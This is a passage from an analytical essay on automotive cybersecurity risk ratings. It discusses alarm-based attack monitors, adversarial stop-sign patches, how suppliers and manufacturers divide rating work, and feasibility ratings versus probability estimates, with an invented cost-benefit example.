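The alarm rate separates the attacks, but it is the share of samples that a monitor flags, which can be very different from the share of attacks it catches. The simulation takes a sample every millisecond, or 9,600 in 9.6 seconds. Freezing the measurement causes over 6,000 alarms, compared with about 96 in normal driving. A car that reacted to a long run of alarms would almost certainly catch this attack, yet the formula treats a third of the risk as undetected. Even the stealthy attack causes about 230 alarms, and a monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might detect the difference. But alarms tend to cluster, and the manoeuvre was new to the detectors, which could also raise the count.

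The formula also treats an alarm as if it prevented the harm. An attack that withholds the measurement gets the lowest possible value because a monitor detects it immediately, but in the simulation the car still left its lane for about a second. An alarm reduces the risk only if the car or driver responds in time, and drivers in OpenPilot simulations often did not respond in time.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it needs no new term, because feasibility already refers to attacks that succeed. An analyst can therefore include getting past the monitor as a step in the attack path. The four crude attacks would fail at that step, provided the alarm triggers a safe response, and only the stealthy ones would remain. The analyst would need test results for the monitor, just as rating a patch requires test results for the camera. For the stop sign, the monitor might compare what the camera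 detects with a stored map, and the attack path would have to include defeating that comparison.

### When the supplier and the manufacturer disagree

A camera supplier may not know the final use of the component it rates, and the manufacturer may be unable to inspect the components of the vehicle it rates. The German car industry association, VDA, has published a matrix that assigns the tasks in ten chapters of the standard to the manufacturer or the supplier, but this does not settle what happens when their ratings differ.

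Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, propose dividing the rating between supplier and manufacturer. The supplier first rates the impact based on its own system, and the manufacturer then adjusts that rating for the type of vehicle, the number of backup systems and the legal requirements of the market. For feasibility, the supplier rates the technical steps needed to compromise its system, and the manufacturer adds the systems an attacker must pass through to reach it. If there are alternative routes, the easiest one determines the feasibility rating. If an attack requires several steps together, each additional step lowers the rating.

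They tried this on an imaginary electric car with a control unit for the rear wheels. The supplier rated the impact of false data causing unintended acceleration as severe. The manufacturer lowered this to major because the central computer could detect and limit abnormal acceleration. The manufacturer also raised the impact of a failed software update from negligible to major.

Ratings can also differ within a single document. In the example, the impact of corrupting the same data is major in one part of the paper and moderate in another. With medium feasibility, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 3 for major impact and 2 for moderate impact. Companies commonly act once the value reaches 3, so this difference could decide whether the control unit gets a safeguard.

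Twelve experts rated the procedure on a five-point scale. Consultants gave it an average of 4.69, researchers 4.40 and suppliers 3.87. The suppliers were least convinced that it would save work (3.43). These scores are opinions about the procedure, and nobody tested whether two teams using it would reach the same security ratings.

For the stop sign, a supplier might assume that the car brakes by itself and rate the impact of a missed sign as severe. A manufacturer whose car only displays the symbol could reasonably lower the rating to major. It might also know that the car stores signs it has already detected, so a patch that fools the detector may still fail against the vehicle. But relying on this kind of backup to adjust a rating requires evidence that the backup would work during an attack. Song and colleagues count backup systems, which does not show whether those systems would fail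 together.

A company that passes a rating to another should therefore state the function it assumed, the safeguards it counted and the tests of those safeguards. Otherwise, a manufacturer may lower a supplier's rating because of a safeguard the supplier has already counted.

### Feasibility or probability

These objections stem from a broader disagreement about whether anyone can give a probability for a rare, deliberate act. itemis argues in its glossary that attackers "don't roll dice", and it holds that security ratings should leave out probabilities of occurrence.

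The best argument for feasibility ratings is that the record of past attempts can show very little. For one city, the upper limit estimated from that record ranged from 0.06 to 60 attempts a year, depending on a guess about reporting, and the publication of an attack pattern could make any such limit irrelevant. A manufacturer can test how hard its camera is to fool, but not how many people will want to fool it. Supporters of feasibility ratings can also argue that a guessed probability is dangerous because it looks like a measurement, and a low guess gives a company an excuse to leave a known weakness in place.

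Supporters of probabilities argue that the attempt rate matters even when a rating leaves it out. Two threats with the same impact and feasibility get the same risk value. Basing spending on that value makes sense only if people attempt both about equally often and the attempts work about equally well. For example, posters that imitate signs get about the same score as patches that hide real ones, but only the posters worked reliably on production cars. A company also can't weigh a risk value from 1 to 5 against a cost in money. A written probability at least lets critics see the assumption and dispute it.

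The two approaches lead to different decisions.

| Situation | With a feasibility rating | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Another year passes without a known attack | the rating stays the same | the expected number of attempts falls a little |
| Someone publishes a pattern that works | the rating rises to high, and the manufacturer acts | the old estimate is useless, and the new one has little data behind it |
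| A safeguard is expensive | the manufacturer still needs it if the risk value is above the company's limit | the manufacturer compares its cost with the harm it prevents |
| An insurer has to set a premium | the rating gives no answer | the premium follows from the expected loss |

In an example with invented numbers, 300 cars pass each patch, 5% of them miss the sign, 3% of those cars' drivers fail to stop, and 1% of those failures end in a collision. One attempt then causes 0.0045 collisions on average. A map check would prevent 90% of these collisions and cost $2 million a year. The manufacturer values each prevented collision at $5 million.

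The check prevents harm worth about $6.1 million if there are 300 attempts a year across the market, and about $0.6 million if there are 30. It is worth buying only in the first case. The feasibility rating is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer that relies on the rating would make the same decision either way, and would probably buy the check if the risk value is 3 or higher.

The calculation can also run backwards, which avoids having to forecast the attempt rate. The check pays for itself if

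attempts per year > $2 million / (0.9 × 0.0045 × $5 million) ≈ 99

The manufacturer then has to judge only whether 99 attempts a year is plausible. That figure may seem implausible today, when no confirmed attack outside research is publicly known, but plausible a week after a working pattern appears online. If installing the check would take two years, the manufacturer can't wait for such a pattern to appear and has to estimate how much harm the delay could cause.

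The objection to probabilities is strongest for the attempt rate, and this approach allows for it there. The objection is much weaker for the other factors, because people can measure how often a camera misses a patched sign, how often drivers correct the error and how often a missed stop ends in a collision, whatever the attacker's motives. A manufacturer that rates only feasibility because attackers don't act at random would give up those measurements as well.
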